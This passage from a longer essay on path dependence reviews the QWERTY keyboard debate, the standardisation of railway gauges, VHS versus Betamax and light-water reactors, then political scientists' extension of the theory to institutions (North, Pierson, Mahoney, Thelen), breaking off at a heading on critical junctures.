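They care only about this kind of inefficiency for two reasons. First, firms and governments can do nothing useful about a loss that nobody could have foreseen and that would now cost more to correct than to bear. Second, a known improvement is a chance to make money. The Navy's figures would imply that retraining repaid its cost at least 23 times in a year. An employer with a large typing pool could have earned that return without waiting for anyone else to switch, since converting a typewriter cost only $5 in the 1930s.

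This is a good argument against a large inefficiency, but a weaker one against a small one. The Western Electric result was a gain of 2.6 per cent after 104 hours of retraining. At that rate a typist saves about 12 minutes in an eight-hour day and needs 500 days of full-time typing to recover the hours spent retraining. Few employers would accept that, even if everyone would have been slightly better off starting with Dvorak. Coordination effects and learned skill could therefore preserve a small loss for generations, while a loss of 40 per cent would give individual employers a strong reason to switch.

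Liebowitz and Margolis also looked at whether QWERTY had faced proper competition in the 1880s. A popular history attributes its victory to a typing contest in Cincinnati in July 1888, which Frank McGurrin, supposedly the world's only touch typist, won on a Remington. But the New York Times reported many such contests in 1888 and 1889. In New York that August, two rivals finished within about two words a minute of McGurrin. The next February, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout, and his companion managed 129 blindfolded.

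These reports refute the story of the lone touch typist. They don't show that QWERTY won on speed, however, because exhibitions compare exceptional people using different machines and texts. If anything, Osborne's performance suggests that a fast alternative could still lose, which is consistent with David's account. Liebowitz and Margolis make a better argument about the typewriter makers, which ran placement services for typists as late as 1923. A maker with a clearly superior layout could itself have trained typists on it and found them jobs.

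### David's answer

David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, complained that his critics had missed the point of the example. History can decide among several outcomes even when they are equally efficient. He had already argued in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure, and that the three degrees of path dependence are of limited use at best.

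David also rejected the appeal to employers' self-interest. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David thought this was circular, since it amounts to saying that markets cannot fail because they would correct any failure. The most profitable choice for one firm, given everything that has already happened, may not be the one that would have been best for everyone together. That is true of small gains, as the Western Electric figures show, but McCloskey's question is still a fair test of the large gains David cited in 1985.

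The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. David argued that once an industry is shown to have coordination or learning effects, economic theory gives no reason to expect the market to choose the best option, so anyone who says it did must supply the evidence. But if theory gives no answer, it doesn't show that the market chose badly either, so David's own claim that QWERTY was "the wrong system" also needs evidence.

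His last objection is harder to dismiss. Comparing keyboards on a modern computer measures only the present loss from an old choice. A full account would add up the losses over the whole period, including the years of heavy manual typewriters, and count the money spent making a poor arrangement more tolerable. It might show a past loss even if switching now would be pointless.

### Was QWERTY an accident?

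The economist Neil Kay disputed a different part of the story. In Sholes's machine the typebars hung in a ring, and neighbouring bars tended to jam when typed in quick succession. There were 26 letters and only 44 bars, so some letters had to hang side by side. Galbraith and Kay argue that Sholes put letters that rarely occur together in English in these adjacent positions. On a Remington No. 7 the adjacent letters all fall within the string QAZSXDCFVGBHNJMK, and few words seem to contain any neighbouring pair from it.

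Kay tested the idea on the roughly 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*. With QWERTY, neighbouring typebars would have had to strike in succession 146 times, or about once every thousand words. This would have happened 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout on the same machine, and even more often with the keys in alphabetical order.

An older count seems to contradict this. *QWERTY* (2015), a student paper, cites Noyes (1982) for the finding that QWERTY uses "close" typebars 26 per cent of the time, against 22 per cent for a random arrangement. But "close" may also include bars that were near each other but not adjacent, so both counts could be correct. Another of the paper's objections is that E and R are next to each other on the keyboard, but they were not adjacent in the ring of typebars, where the jams happened.

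Kay's work shows that QWERTY suited the machine Sholes built better than Dvorak would have. It also contradicts the common belief that Sholes wanted to slow typists down. Galbraith and Kay examined about 600 letters and other documents from Densmore's papers and found that the inventors repeatedly worried about speed.

David, though, had already explained the layout in his 1985 article as an attempt to reduce typebar clashes, and he had never called it arbitrary. He later clarified that by "historical accident" he meant a choice made for reasons unrelated to what was eventually at stake. Such a choice can be deliberate. Preventing jams was a good reason to choose a layout for an 1870s typewriter, but it is irrelevant to typing on a laptop.

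Galbraith and Kay add that QWERTY was part of a clever patent strategy. Sholes's 1878 patent includes a drawing of the layout but doesn't claim it. They argue that the drawing kept anyone else from patenting the layout, while leaving the layout unexplained kept its design principle secret, so rivals could copy it but wouldn't know how to design another that worked as well.

The evidence for this is thin. The letters hardly mention keyboard design. Galbraith and Kay take this silence as a sign of secrecy, though they also call the layout "just one more technical fix" among many. The silence could equally mean that the inventors considered the layout a minor matter. In November 1872 Densmore wrote to his stepson that he was getting used to the new keyboard after typing only two letters on it. He thought the change made little difference, but that it was better to have all the machines alike.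 Switching was evidently easy before anyone had learned to touch-type.

QWERTY's European variants are similarly hard to interpret. Germans use QWERTZ, the French use AZERTY, and Italian typewriters had QZERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis regard the basic layout's spread abroad as evidence of its quality, because Remington's lead in America should have mattered little in other countries. Galbraith and Kay stress how long the variants have lasted but admit that little is known about their origins. One typewriter sold in France, the Adler, had a QWERTY keyboard in 1901 and AZERTY by 1911, and the reason for the change is unrecorded. The variants fit David's account at least as well as Liebowitz and Margolis's. French keyboards have A where English ones have Q, and the survival of that difference is easier to explain by what people in each country have learned than by any advantage in speed.

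Galbraith and Kay tried to explain why QWERTY outlived the jamming problem by comparing how often different layouts make typists alternate hands, which tends to speed up typing. QWERTY alternates hands on six of the ten most common two-letter sequences in English and four of the five most common three-letter ones. For example, typing "the" on QWERTY uses the left hand, then the right, then the left, while Dvorak puts both T and H under the right hand. QWERTY alternated hands more often than Dvorak and the other historical layouts they tried, but fifteen short sequences are a small sample of English.

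They also point out that anyone can now rearrange a computer keyboard with free software but hardly anyone does, and they conclude that QWERTY's survival doesn't depend on its history. But the software changes only the machine, and an experienced typist needs something like 100 hours to recover her speed, while a beginner usually learns the layout on the keyboard in front of her. The fact that so few people switch is still good evidence that no alternative offers most people a large gain. Many people don't need more speed. In a study of 168,000 volunteers that Galbraith and Kay cite, the largest group were slow, careful typists.

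### Laboratory markets

Nobody can be sure which real keyboard layout is better, but an experimenter can make one product better by setting the payoffs in advance. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan did this in *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009), where players chose between two platforms whose value depended on who else joined. In 60 rounds, the players never got stuck on the inferior platform, even when it had a head start.

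The result shows that coordination effects alone are not enough to lock a market into the worse option. It also puts a rough upper limit on how often that happens under the same conditions. If each round independently had a one-in-twenty chance of getting stuck, 60 rounds without a single case would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. The limit is looser if the same players take part in several rounds, because what they learn in one round affects the next.

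Conditions in a national market are very different from those in the laboratory. Laboratory players can quickly see that a choice has a low payoff and switch without giving up a skill that took months to acquire. A typist in 1900 had to choose a typing course before she knew which machines her future employers would own, and new typists and offices kept arriving for decades. The experiment leaves out most of David's third cause, the difficulty of unlearning a layout, so it can't show whether a country full of trained typists would have switched. But it does make it harder to assume that an early lead is enough to cause lock-in.

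### Which claims survive

QWERTY has outlasted Sholes's machine, the typewriters that replaced it and the typewriter itself, so the durability of old equipment can't explain why the layout persists.

David's explanation of why QWERTY persists still largely holds. Typists' skills had to match their machines and were costly to replace, so even makers whose machines didn't jam eventually adopted QWERTY. It is less certain that a slightly different start would have produced a different winner. Kay's count suggests that QWERTY gave Remington's early machines an advantage over some other layouts, so their lead may have owed less to luck than David supposed. Remington kept making typewriters of this kind until 1915, well after QWERTY had become the industry standard.

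The evidence does not support the claim that QWERTY is badly inferior. That claim rested mainly on the Navy experiment, and the later retraining studies found a gain of at most 2.6 per cent. QWERTY may still have a small disadvantage, especially for beginners, but the evidence doesn't show that trained typists would recover the cost of switching. These experiments don't settle whether offices in the 1890s missed a better layout, because they all tested Dvorak's keyboard, which nobody could have bought at the time. The alternative those offices could have bought was the Ideal, and settling the question would require a fair trial of it against QWERTY.

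## Railway gauges, video recorders and nuclear reactors

The keyboard contest happened more or less once, so nobody can see how it would have gone from a different start. But railway builders on several continents separately chose a track gauge, the distance between the inside faces of the two rails. Puffert (2001) therefore considers gauge a better test of path dependence than QWERTY in *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks*, as historians can compare many well-documented local outcomes.

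### How one line set the gauge for a region

The most common gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, comes from a group of coal lines near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson tried out early steam locomotives. For the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, he widened their gauge of 4 feet 8 inches by half an inch to give the wheels more room. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Engineers from other countries visited the new railway and copied its gauge at home as part of what was then best practice.

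American engineers copied it loosely. According to Puffert's *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* (2000), New York's railroad commissioners concluded only that the rails should be "about five feet" apart, and by 1832 builders had introduced four gauges between 4 feet 8½ inches and 5 feet. Hardly anyone minded, because the early lines connected a city with its hinterland or a river, and few people expected them to join up. An anonymous writer in the *American Rail-road Journal* did, and warned in 1832 that the lines would soon meet and that a law in two or three states could prevent the trouble.

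The first railway in an area usually took the gauge its chief engineer had used before. Later railways nearly always took the gauge of the line they would connect with, so a region's gauge depended on which early line others wanted to join. Most of the first railways in the American South used 4 feet 8½ inches, but none grew into a large network. The merchants of Charleston, whose railway had a gauge of 5 feet, promoted a chain of lines westward that reached the Mississippi in 1857. Railways from Savannah, Mobile and New Orleans connected to it, and the whole region ended up with the 5-foot gauge. In Ohio, the promoters of one early railway bought a locomotive left over from a cancelled order, reportedly because they liked its whistle. They built their track to fit it, at 4 feet 10 inches, and most of the state's railways adopted the same gauge.

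A few builders deliberately chose incompatible gauges. The New York promoters of the Erie Railroad chose 6 feet partly to stop rivals from drawing off their traffic, and North Carolina banned the 5-foot gauge to steer trade towards its own ports. By the mid-1860s North America had nine regions, each with its own prevailing gauge. From an average point on the network, a train could reach only 17 or 18 per cent of the continent's track without a change of gauge.

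Arthur's adopters respond to the total number of earlier users, so his model leads to a single winner rather than a patchwork. Puffert adapted it by placing 256 railway lines on a grid, where each line values a gauge G at

V(G) = D(G) + μM(G) + νN(G).

D is how highly the line's engineers rate the gauge, M is the number of neighbouring lines that use it, and N is the number of lines in the connected network that the new line would join. In Puffert's main version, μ is 1, ν is 0.08, and no engineer's preference for one gauge over the other exceeds 0.5, so the gauge of a single neighbouring line outweighs any engineer's preference. Once the grid is full, a line may convert at a cost of 10.

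One run produced a broad-gauge network of 160 lines and two narrow-gauge networks of 81 and 15. A line at the edge of the smallest network, with equal numbers of neighbours on each gauge, would gain 0.08 × (160 − 15), or 11.6, by converting. That exceeds the cost of conversion, and that whole network converted. A similar line in the network of 81 would gain only 0.08 × (160 − 81), or about 6.3, and all but one of that network's lines stayed narrow. Puffert then shifted the engineers' preferences by one part in ten thousand, which changed the original choice of one line. That line joined the two narrow networks into one larger than either broad network, and eventually every line on the grid was narrow.

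The model leaves out mountains, rivers and cities, and its railway companies neither look far ahead nor negotiate. That is a fair description of how companies behaved in the 1840s, but by the 1870s they were doing both.

### Gateway devices

Where two gauges met, railways at first moved the goods from one car to another. Later they used gateway devices, which let two incompatible standards work together. A third rail let trains of both gauges use the same track if the gauges differed by several inches. For smaller differences, railways fitted cars with extra-wide wheels. They could also lift a car with a steam hoist and swap its bogies, the frames that hold the wheels.

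The devices that let cars run on different gauges were expensive to use. Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, describes yards full of spare bogies, which required extra sidings and clerks. A car on borrowed bogies had to travel slowly and could tip over on a curve. In Ohio, cars with wide wheels swayed and damaged the track. Canada's Grand Trunk Railway tried wheels that could slide along their axles to fit either gauge, but they worked badly, and the company converted its track instead.

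A gateway device can reduce the pressure to standardise by making a break of gauge easier to tolerate, but it can also make standardising cheaper. The Erie finished laying a third rail along its main line in 1878, and its branches, about 1,500 miles of track, could then convert at any time. It kept running some broad-gauge trains until the early 1880s, so locomotives that couldn't be altered stayed in use until they wore out.

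### Thirteen thousand miles in two days

Growing trade between regions made breaks in gauge more costly. Much of the Midwest's grain began and ended its journey on track of 4 feet 8½ inches but crossed Ohio or southern Ontario on another gauge. The railways at either end therefore had the most to gain from removing the difference. Two of them paid a large share of the cost of a third rail across Ontario, which opened in 1866. Three years later the Pennsylvania Railroad leased three routes across Ohio and narrowed their track. By the early 1880s the South was the only large region left with a different gauge.

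A southern railway had little reason to convert by itself. Gross explains that a line on the region's border would only move the break in gauge from one end of its track to the other, while a line in the interior would cut itself off from its neighbours. Lines with strong northern connections converted first. The Illinois Central changed its 548-mile route to New Orleans in 1881, and the Mobile and Ohio followed in 1885. These conversions created new breaks inside the South and put competing routes at a disadvantage.

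Most of the remaining mileage belonged to members of the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, a cartel that had fixed freight rates and shared out traffic since 1875. At their convention in July 1885, the members decided to convert their tracks the following year. They settled the details in February 1886, choosing the Pennsylvania Railroad's gauge of 4 feet 9 inches, which was close enough to the standard gauge for trains to run on both.

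*The Change Of Gauge Of Southern Railroads In 1886 Part 3*, on Chest of Books, describes how one railway prepared. About a week before the main change, its crews converted some 200 miles between Rome, Georgia, and Selma, Alabama, while men from other divisions came to watch and help. The railway spent the last 48 hours before the main change clearing its line. On 31 May and 1 June, crews across the South converted about 13,000 miles of track in 36 hours by pulling up spikes, pushing one rail three inches inwards and driving the spikes back in.

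Gross puts the total cost at $1.2 million or more, about $92 a mile. Puffert estimates $150 a mile for track and equipment, which would make the total nearly $2 million. Either way, it was a good investment. One company spent almost twice as much per mile as the railway on which Gross based his estimate, but its total bill was still only 1.6 times what breaks of gauge had directly cost it in the previous year. It would have recovered the money in about 19 months, even without new traffic.

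Gross also used the cartel's records to follow freight on 52 routes from northern ports to southern cities. On the shorter routes, where a break of gauge made up more of the total cost, the railways' share of traffic rose from an average of 40 per cent to 56 per cent. They took this traffic from steamships, which the breaks had never affected. Total shipments grew no faster on these routes than on longer ones. Shippers got a better service, but the cartel barely changed its prices, so the railways kept the savings.

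It is less clear that the South needed a cartel to do this. Gross argues that the cartel gave the railways a place to coordinate and enough control over prices to recover their costs, and he thinks the change might not have happened then, or on that scale, without it. But Puffert describes informal talks among the managers of the major lines, and other regions had already converted through leases and side payments. In all these cases, an organisation or a small group stood to gain from the whole network and could get the individual lines to convert.

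### Breaks of gauge that lasted

In the early 1850s New South Wales chose a gauge of 5 feet 3 inches and persuaded Victoria and South Australia to do the same. It then hired a new chief engineer and switched to 4 feet 8½ inches on his advice. Victoria, which had already ordered equipment, appealed to the British colonial administration, but Britain declined to interfere.

Fixing Australia's mismatched railway gauges would have cost £15,000 to £20,000 in 1853. The estimate was £2.4 million by 1897 and £12.1 million by 1913, at least 600 times the original figure. Each new mile of track added to the cost of conversion, and the government-owned railways couldn't agree on how to divide it. The national government finally paid for standard-gauge routes linking the state capitals between 1957 and 1982. Victoria and South Australia converted their most important lines in the 1990s, but Puffert's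 *Tracks across Continents, Paths through History* describes breaks of gauge within the country as a continuing and expensive burden on trade.

Spain's engineers chose a gauge of 1,672 millimetres, about 5 feet 6 inches, in the 1840s because they thought it technically more advanced. The Netherlands and the German state of Baden also began with broad gauges, but both converted in the 1850s, when their networks were small and they were losing traffic or wanted links with their neighbours. Spain had little rail trade with the rest of Europe until it joined the European economy more fully in the late twentieth century. By then, an estimate put the cost of conversion at $5 billion, roughly a hundred times what the American South paid, after adjusting for inflation. To make a future conversion cheaper, Spain is replacing old sleepers with concrete ones that can take either gauge. Meanwhile, it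 has built its high-speed lines to the standard gauge, which creates a break of gauge within Spain.

Most railway engineers would now choose a gauge somewhat broader than the standard one, but they expect the gain to be small. The larger loss came from having several gauges at once, and Puffert attributes it mainly to builders who couldn't foresee how much traffic would pass between their lines. He thinks the history supports both sides of the dispute about path dependence. Early accidents decided which gauges spread, as Arthur's theory predicts, and people looking for profit later removed much of the waste, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect.

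### VHS and Betamax

Unlike railway gauges, each video format had a company behind it that stood to profit from its use. Sony introduced Betamax in 1975, and its Japanese rival JVC followed with VHS in 1976. A cassette made for one wouldn't play on the other. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) reports that Betamax fell behind in market share during 1978 and kept declining. Sony began making VHS recorders in 1988, according to a teaching case from NYU Stern.

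Arthur attributed the result to film rental. Shops stocked more films for the format with more users, and new buyers chose the format with more films. He suggested tentatively that if Betamax had the better picture, as many people believed, the market had not produced the best outcome.

Video rental can't explain how VHS got ahead of Betamax. Puffert, who summarises the research, reports that Cusumano and colleagues found the rental effect to be real, but VHS already had a strong lead when the rental market appeared. The effect can explain why Sony eventually gave up Betamax instead of keeping it as a minority format.

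Cusumano and colleagues attribute VHS's early lead to three decisions. JVC shared VHS with several large competitors, while Sony went ahead without major partners. The VHS group quickly built a lot of factory capacity. JVC also chose a longer playing time, while Sony chose a smaller cassette, which at first could not hold a whole American football game. Manufacturers and distributors then began to back VHS because they saw others backing it and expected it to win. One of the researchers, Richard Rosenbloom, told Puffert that many of these firms had already foreseen a market for recorded films. Adaptive expectations therefore helped VHS before there were many films to rent.

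Liebowitz and Margolis thought VHS won for a much simpler reason, which was that people wanted to record long programmes and VHS let them. They also presented substantial evidence that Betamax was not the better system for home users, which undermines the popular story that the worse product won.

The two accounts agree that playing time mattered but disagree about how long. If the playing time of Sony's cassettes was too short only for the first few years, a temporary defect gave VHS a lead that feedback made permanent, and a slightly different cassette in 1975 might have changed the outcome. Liebowitz argued in 2002 that VHS's advantage was itself permanent. The larger VHS cassette held more tape, so for any given playing time a VHS machine could run the tape faster and record a better picture. In that case, VHS might have won from a range of starting points.

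In *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, Park (2004) simulated how the American market might have developed under other conditions and found no irreversible critical mass, or number of users beyond which a format was certain to succeed. Sony's actual countermoves interrupted the rise of VHS only temporarily. This is consistent with VHS having a continuing advantage, which could equally have been its many manufacturers or its cassette. The evidence that the inferior format won is therefore weak, but there is fairly good evidence that expectations and video rental increased VHS's lead.

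Changing formats was expensive for households, which had to buy a new recorder and replace their tapes, but much easier for manufacturers, as Sony's switch to VHS showed. The NYU Stern case notes that JVC limited what it earned on its investment by sharing VHS so widely. Manufacturers agreed on a common DVD format before selling any players, so there was no early leader for buyers to follow.

### Light-water reactors

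A light-water reactor uses ordinary water both to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. The gas-cooled reactors that Britain and France built first use carbon dioxide to carry the heat and graphite to slow the neutrons. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, gas-cooled designs seemed likely to dominate in the early years of civilian nuclear power.

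Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traces light water's success to the United States Navy, which adopted it for submarines and developed it heavily. A submarine needs a compact reactor, while compactness matters far less in a power station, but by the time utilities began to want reactors, light water had a long head start. Cowan also argues, in Puffert's summary, that the American government hurried the design into civilian use because, during the Cold War, demonstrating a peaceful use of nuclear energy quickly was more valuable than looking for the most efficient reactor.

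The first full-scale civilian nuclear power station in the United States, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, opened in 1957. The government paid for most of it, and the Navy's reactor team directed the work. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water stations at fixed prices and lost a lot of money on them, but gained orders and experience. Liebowitz and Margolis had expected the owner of a *better* technology to sell below cost until it caught on. With reactors, the owners of the leading technology sold below cost, which made it harder for other technologies to catch up.

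Exports extended the lead of American reactor designs. A 1958 agreement between the United States and Euratom, the European atomic energy body, offered credit and guaranteed fuel for these designs. In 1969 France abandoned its own gas-cooled design and went on to build light-water reactors under an American licence.

Cowan argued that light-water reactors persisted mainly because engineers learned from each one they built, which made the next a more sensible choice. But American construction costs rose steeply in the 1970s instead of falling with experience, even though utilities were building more of these reactors than ever. Engineers may still have been learning, since larger stations and stricter safety rules could have offset any savings. Experience may have helped more by giving buyers established suppliers, trained operators and a design that regulators already understood.

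Cowan writes that light water "is considered inferior to other technologies". Gas-cooled reactors, one alternative, have some physical advantages. Gas can leave the reactor much hotter than water can, so Britain's second-generation gas-cooled stations turn about 40 per cent of their heat into electricity, compared with about a third in a typical light-water station. The large mass of graphite in these reactors also warms up slowly, which gives operators more time to respond if cooling fails.

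The record of actual gas-cooled stations is much less encouraging. Dungeness B, which Britain began building in the mid-1960s, didn't supply electricity until 1983. Fort St Vrain, a helium-cooled station in Colorado, closed in 1989 after years of frequent breakdowns. Britain itself chose light water for Sizewell B. The gas-cooled stations may have suffered from the inexperience that Cowan describes, especially as Britain divided its second generation among several designs, but that can't be tested without building many more of them. The evidence supports only Cowan's cautious claim, as Puffert reports it, that other designs *may* have been superior with the same amount of development.

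Alternatives to light water are still a small minority in 2026. In China, a demonstration station with two helium-cooled reactors entered commercial operation at Shidao Bay in December 2023. In the United States, TerraPower is building a sodium-cooled power station in Wyoming, and Kairos Power is building a demonstration reactor cooled by molten salt in Tennessee. Neither design has a commercial operating record yet, so a utility that wants a design with a long history will probably still choose light water.

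### What an organised actor could change

Gauges persisted because of coordination effects between neighbouring lines, which an organisation controlling or representing the whole network could overcome. British coal wagons show the difference such an organisation can make. In the early twentieth century, collieries owned many of the small, badly maintained wagons that British railways had to haul. According to Puffert, the economic historian Peter Scott estimated that larger wagons owned by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned a social return of about 24 per cent on the investment. But the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, and the law required them to compensate the owners. The small wagons stayed in service until the government nationalised the coal and railway industries after the Second World War.

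Some researchers had defended the wagons as suitable for small deliveries, but Scott found that few customers benefited from such deliveries. Of these cases, this one is probably the closest to a remediable inefficiency, though Scott didn't work out what changing the law sooner would have cost.

An organised actor makes reversal easy only if coordination is the main obstacle. The southern railways could agree on a date and then needed little more than crews with hammers. Spain still faces a $5 billion bill for conversion, even though it doesn't have to settle a quarrel between colonies. With video recorders, the organised effort came at the start, when JVC shaped expectations by recruiting other manufacturers.

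Reactors depended more on learning, which is harder to transfer by agreement. France could switch quickly from gas cooling to light water because one state-owned utility ordered its reactors, it had built only a few gas-cooled ones, and American companies could sell it a light-water design they already knew how to build. A government switching the other way could place the orders just as easily, but it would have to pay to develop much of the missing experience itself.

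## How political scientists carried the theory to institutions

In the railway, video and reactor cases, a company or a government could usually switch technologies if it was willing to pay. A government's own constitution and laws may be harder to change, because the people who would have to change them hold office under them. Political scientists therefore asked whether institutions become locked in the way technologies do.

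Political scientists started from *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990) by the economist Douglass North. He used "institutions" to mean the rules of a society, from constitutions and property law to informal customs. He wanted to know why poor countries had not copied the rules of rich ones. Standard theory, as Pierson summarises it, predicts that they would do so and catch up fairly quickly, but most had not.

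North argued that institutions have the same four sources of increasing returns that Arthur found in technologies. Writing a constitution from scratch, as the Americans did in 1787, takes much work that later generations need not repeat. Firms, lawyers and officials learn to operate under the rules they have. Contracts written under a rule fit with other contracts written under it. As more people rely on the rule, everyone becomes more confident that it will last.

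This can happen even if the rule is a bad one. North observed that if a society's institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. They then have skills and ships that would be worth much less under rules that rewarded honest trade.

North thought the effect was strongest where many institutions support one another. He held that "the interdependent web of an institutional matrix" produces "massive increasing returns". A bankruptcy law, for example, is more useful in a country with trained judges, reliable accounts and banks that know how to lend against property. A poor country that copies only the law gets little from it, and so has little reason to copy the next institution.

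He thought increasing returns could keep a country poor only if people also found it hard to see how their institutions harmed them, or to negotiate replacements. Pierson based his argument largely on these obstacles, which he thought were worse in politics than in markets.

### Four features of politics

Much of politics is about public goods such as national defence, which people enjoy whether or not they have paid. Since everyone would like somebody else to pay, governments compel people to contribute. An employee with an annoying boss can look for another job, but a citizen who dislikes a law has to obey it, move abroad or persuade enough other people to change it.

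Pierson's first reason to expect increasing returns in politics is that people need to act together. Joining a new party is a waste of effort unless many others join too, and somebody must pay to organise it before it has members to fund it. The side that comes second may also get nothing, so people look for the side that others will back. Established parties therefore have a large advantage over newcomers. Pierson cites Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan's work on Europe, where old political divisions produced party systems that stayed "frozen" long afterwards.

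Politics is also dense with institutions. Laws bind even people who object to them, so nearly everyone acquires skills and contacts that suit the existing rules, as an official does by mastering a tax code. Pierson counts ordinary policies as institutions, along with constitutions, although policies are generally easier to change.

Power can also reinforce itself, as when a party that wins narrowly redraws the electoral districts and wins the next election comfortably. Drawing on John Gaventa's study of an Appalachian valley, Pierson argues that a conflict between fairly equal sides can become so uneven that the weaker side stops fighting. In such cases, the absence of protest is poor evidence that people accept the arrangement.

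Finally, it is hard to tell whether a policy is working. A firm that makes a bad product soon sees its sales fall, but a government has no price signal to show that its school policy has failed. The results may take years to appear, many other things will have changed by then, and voters pay attention only occasionally. Pierson adds that political beliefs can themselves be path dependent.

Two of these features, the difficulty of organising a party and the use of office to gain more power, can make each step along a path more likely than the one before. Opacity mainly stops people from noticing a mistake, which would help a bad policy survive even if its benefits never grew.

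### Why reversal is harder than in a market

Pierson then gives three reasons why political actors find it harder to leave a path once they are on it.

Competition and learning are weaker in politics than in markets. A badly run firm can lose its customers to a rival, but a badly run pensions ministry has few rivals that could replace it. He grants that elections and relations between states do involve competition. Governments sometimes learn by trial and error, but nothing forces them to act on what they have learned.

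Politicians also have short time horizons. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, rejected an adviser's plea to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security because he did not want to waste "a lot of political capital on some other guy's problem" in 2010. Suppose a reform costs 10 a year for two years and then brings in 5 a year for thirty. At a discount rate of 5 per cent it is worth about 51 today, and a firm's owner could collect that value by selling the firm. A politician who faces an election in two years will have incurred the cost of 20 by then but received none of the gains, and she cannot sell those gains to her successor.

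The last obstacle is that politicians put up barriers against their rivals, such as strict amendment rules. Pierson quotes the political scientist Terry Moe, who argued that politicians "purposely create structures that even they cannot control". A majority can protect an agency from its opponents this way, but only by giving up some of its own power over the agency.

Governments have one advantage over markets because they can order everyone to change at once. Pierson's example is Britain's change to the metric system. He treats it as a modest exception, since switching costs were low and the main difficulty was getting people to change together, much as with the railway gauge of the American South. The change is still incomplete, as British road signs give distances in miles.

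### Whether this shows that political lock-in is common

Liebowitz and Margolis had argued that markets seldom stay on a path people know is worse, because somebody can profit from moving to a better one. Pierson replied that nobody can patent a constitution or raise venture capital for a fairer court system. The patents and capital markets that are supposed to correct mistakes are themselves products of law and politics, so they can't explain how a country without them would get them. Pierson found it telling that Liebowitz and Margolis never cite North.

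The reply also applies to parts of the economy. When firms in the same trade cluster in one city, each attracts suppliers and skilled workers who benefit the others. No single investor can collect all the gains from starting such a cluster in a better location, so investors seeking profit may not start one.

Pierson's argument is a good answer to anyone who expects politics to correct itself as markets do, but it shows only that politics lacks a particular set of remedies. If a harmful arrangement arises, it should therefore last longer in politics than in a market. The argument gives no estimate of how often such arrangements arise.

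An estimate would also need, at minimum, evidence that increasing returns are strong enough to outweigh people's differing preferences, as in Arthur's model, and that any inefficiency could be remedied. Pierson says that most policies are "remarkably durable", but a policy may last simply because most people still want it.

He aims to explain why societies take different directions, which he can do without showing that any of them chose badly. His article therefore supports a claim about persistence and its causes much better than a claim about widespread, avoidable harm.

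### Four reasons an institution might last

Mahoney (2000), in *Path dependence in historical sociology*, makes the theory easier to test by distinguishing the reasons institutions persist. He reserves the term "path dependence" for sequences that begin with a contingent event, one that existing theory would not have predicted, and then continue for reasons separate from that event. He gives four kinds of explanation for this persistence, and each implies a different way for the institution to end.

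| Explanation | Why the institution persists | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | People expect to gain more by keeping it than by switching | Competition or learning that changes the comparison |
| Function | It meets a need of the larger system | An outside shock that changes what the system needs |
| Power | An elite benefits from it and can defend it | A weaker elite or stronger opponents |
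| Legitimacy | People believe that it is right | A change in their values or beliefs |

Suppose a country keeps conscription long after its neighbours have given it up. If the reason is utility, meaning that politicians think a professional army would cost too much, they should change their minds once the neighbours show that it is cheaper. If conscription persists because it holds together a country with several languages, it should continue despite that evidence until something else unites the country or the country breaks up. If it persists because senior officers are defending their own positions, its survival should depend on their influence over the government. And if citizens think it fair that everyone serves, conscription could survive both the evidence about cost and the officers' loss of influence.

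Only the utility explanation closely resembles Arthur's. Power fits the narrow sense of path dependence if the institution makes its defenders stronger, so that they can extend it and become stronger still. If the officers were just as powerful before conscription began, their power explains why conscription persists but doesn't make it path dependent. Similarly, legitimacy fits only if it grows because people have lived with the institution.

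The functional explanation needs the most care. Pierson warns against assuming that an institution arose because of the purpose it now serves, since it may have begun by accident or for reasons that no longer apply. In Mahoney's version, several institutions could have met the need, and history determined which one did. An investigator has to show that those alternatives existed.

The typology is also easy to misuse after the fact. When an institution collapses, someone can nearly always find that values had shifted or an elite had weakened. The predictions are more useful if someone measured opinion or influence and committed to one explanation beforehand.

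### Do increasing returns fit politics at all?

According to Crouch (2002), social scientists took up path dependence to explain why people may fail to respond to a changed environment even when responding would leave them better off overall. Arthur's model explains this by increasing returns. In his working paper *Path Dependence*, the political scientist Herman Schwartz questions whether increasing returns fit politics.

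The doubt is reasonable. In Arthur's model, people adopt a technology one at a time, and each adoption raises the payoff for the next person. A compulsory law has nearly all its users on its first day, so their number can't keep rising. Any increasing returns must come from longer use, as people learn the law and build other arrangements around it, or from other countries copying it. Many laws also benefit some people at the expense of others. If a tariff becomes more valuable to steelmakers each year and more expensive for carmakers, it isn't obvious what "increasing returns" would mean.

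Resistance to a reform therefore isn't evidence of increasing returns, since it may come from a vested interest that was just as strong at the start. To show increasing returns, an investigator would have to find that leaving the institution had become less attractive over time, relative to staying, for the people who must agree to a change.

Thelen (1999), in *Historical Institutionalism in Comparative Politics*, made the related objection that the keyboard model is too contingent at the start and too deterministic afterwards. Political choices are rarely as open as the first few draws from an urn, because some groups are already stronger than others. The losers of a political fight also remain, unlike a failed product. They may adapt to the new institution and use it for purposes its founders never intended, or wait until they are strong enough to attack it. Thelen's account therefore leaves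 more room for gradual change than Arthur's model does.

An institution can also create its own opponents. A tax weakens itself if it drives its payers to organise, as does a one-party state that educates a middle class and then excludes it. *The Development of Political Institutions* has a chapter on such self-undermining processes as well as one on path dependence. North's and Pierson's arguments do not rule these processes out, so anyone who claims that an institution reinforces itself also has to look for ways it may be undermining itself.

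### Critical junctures

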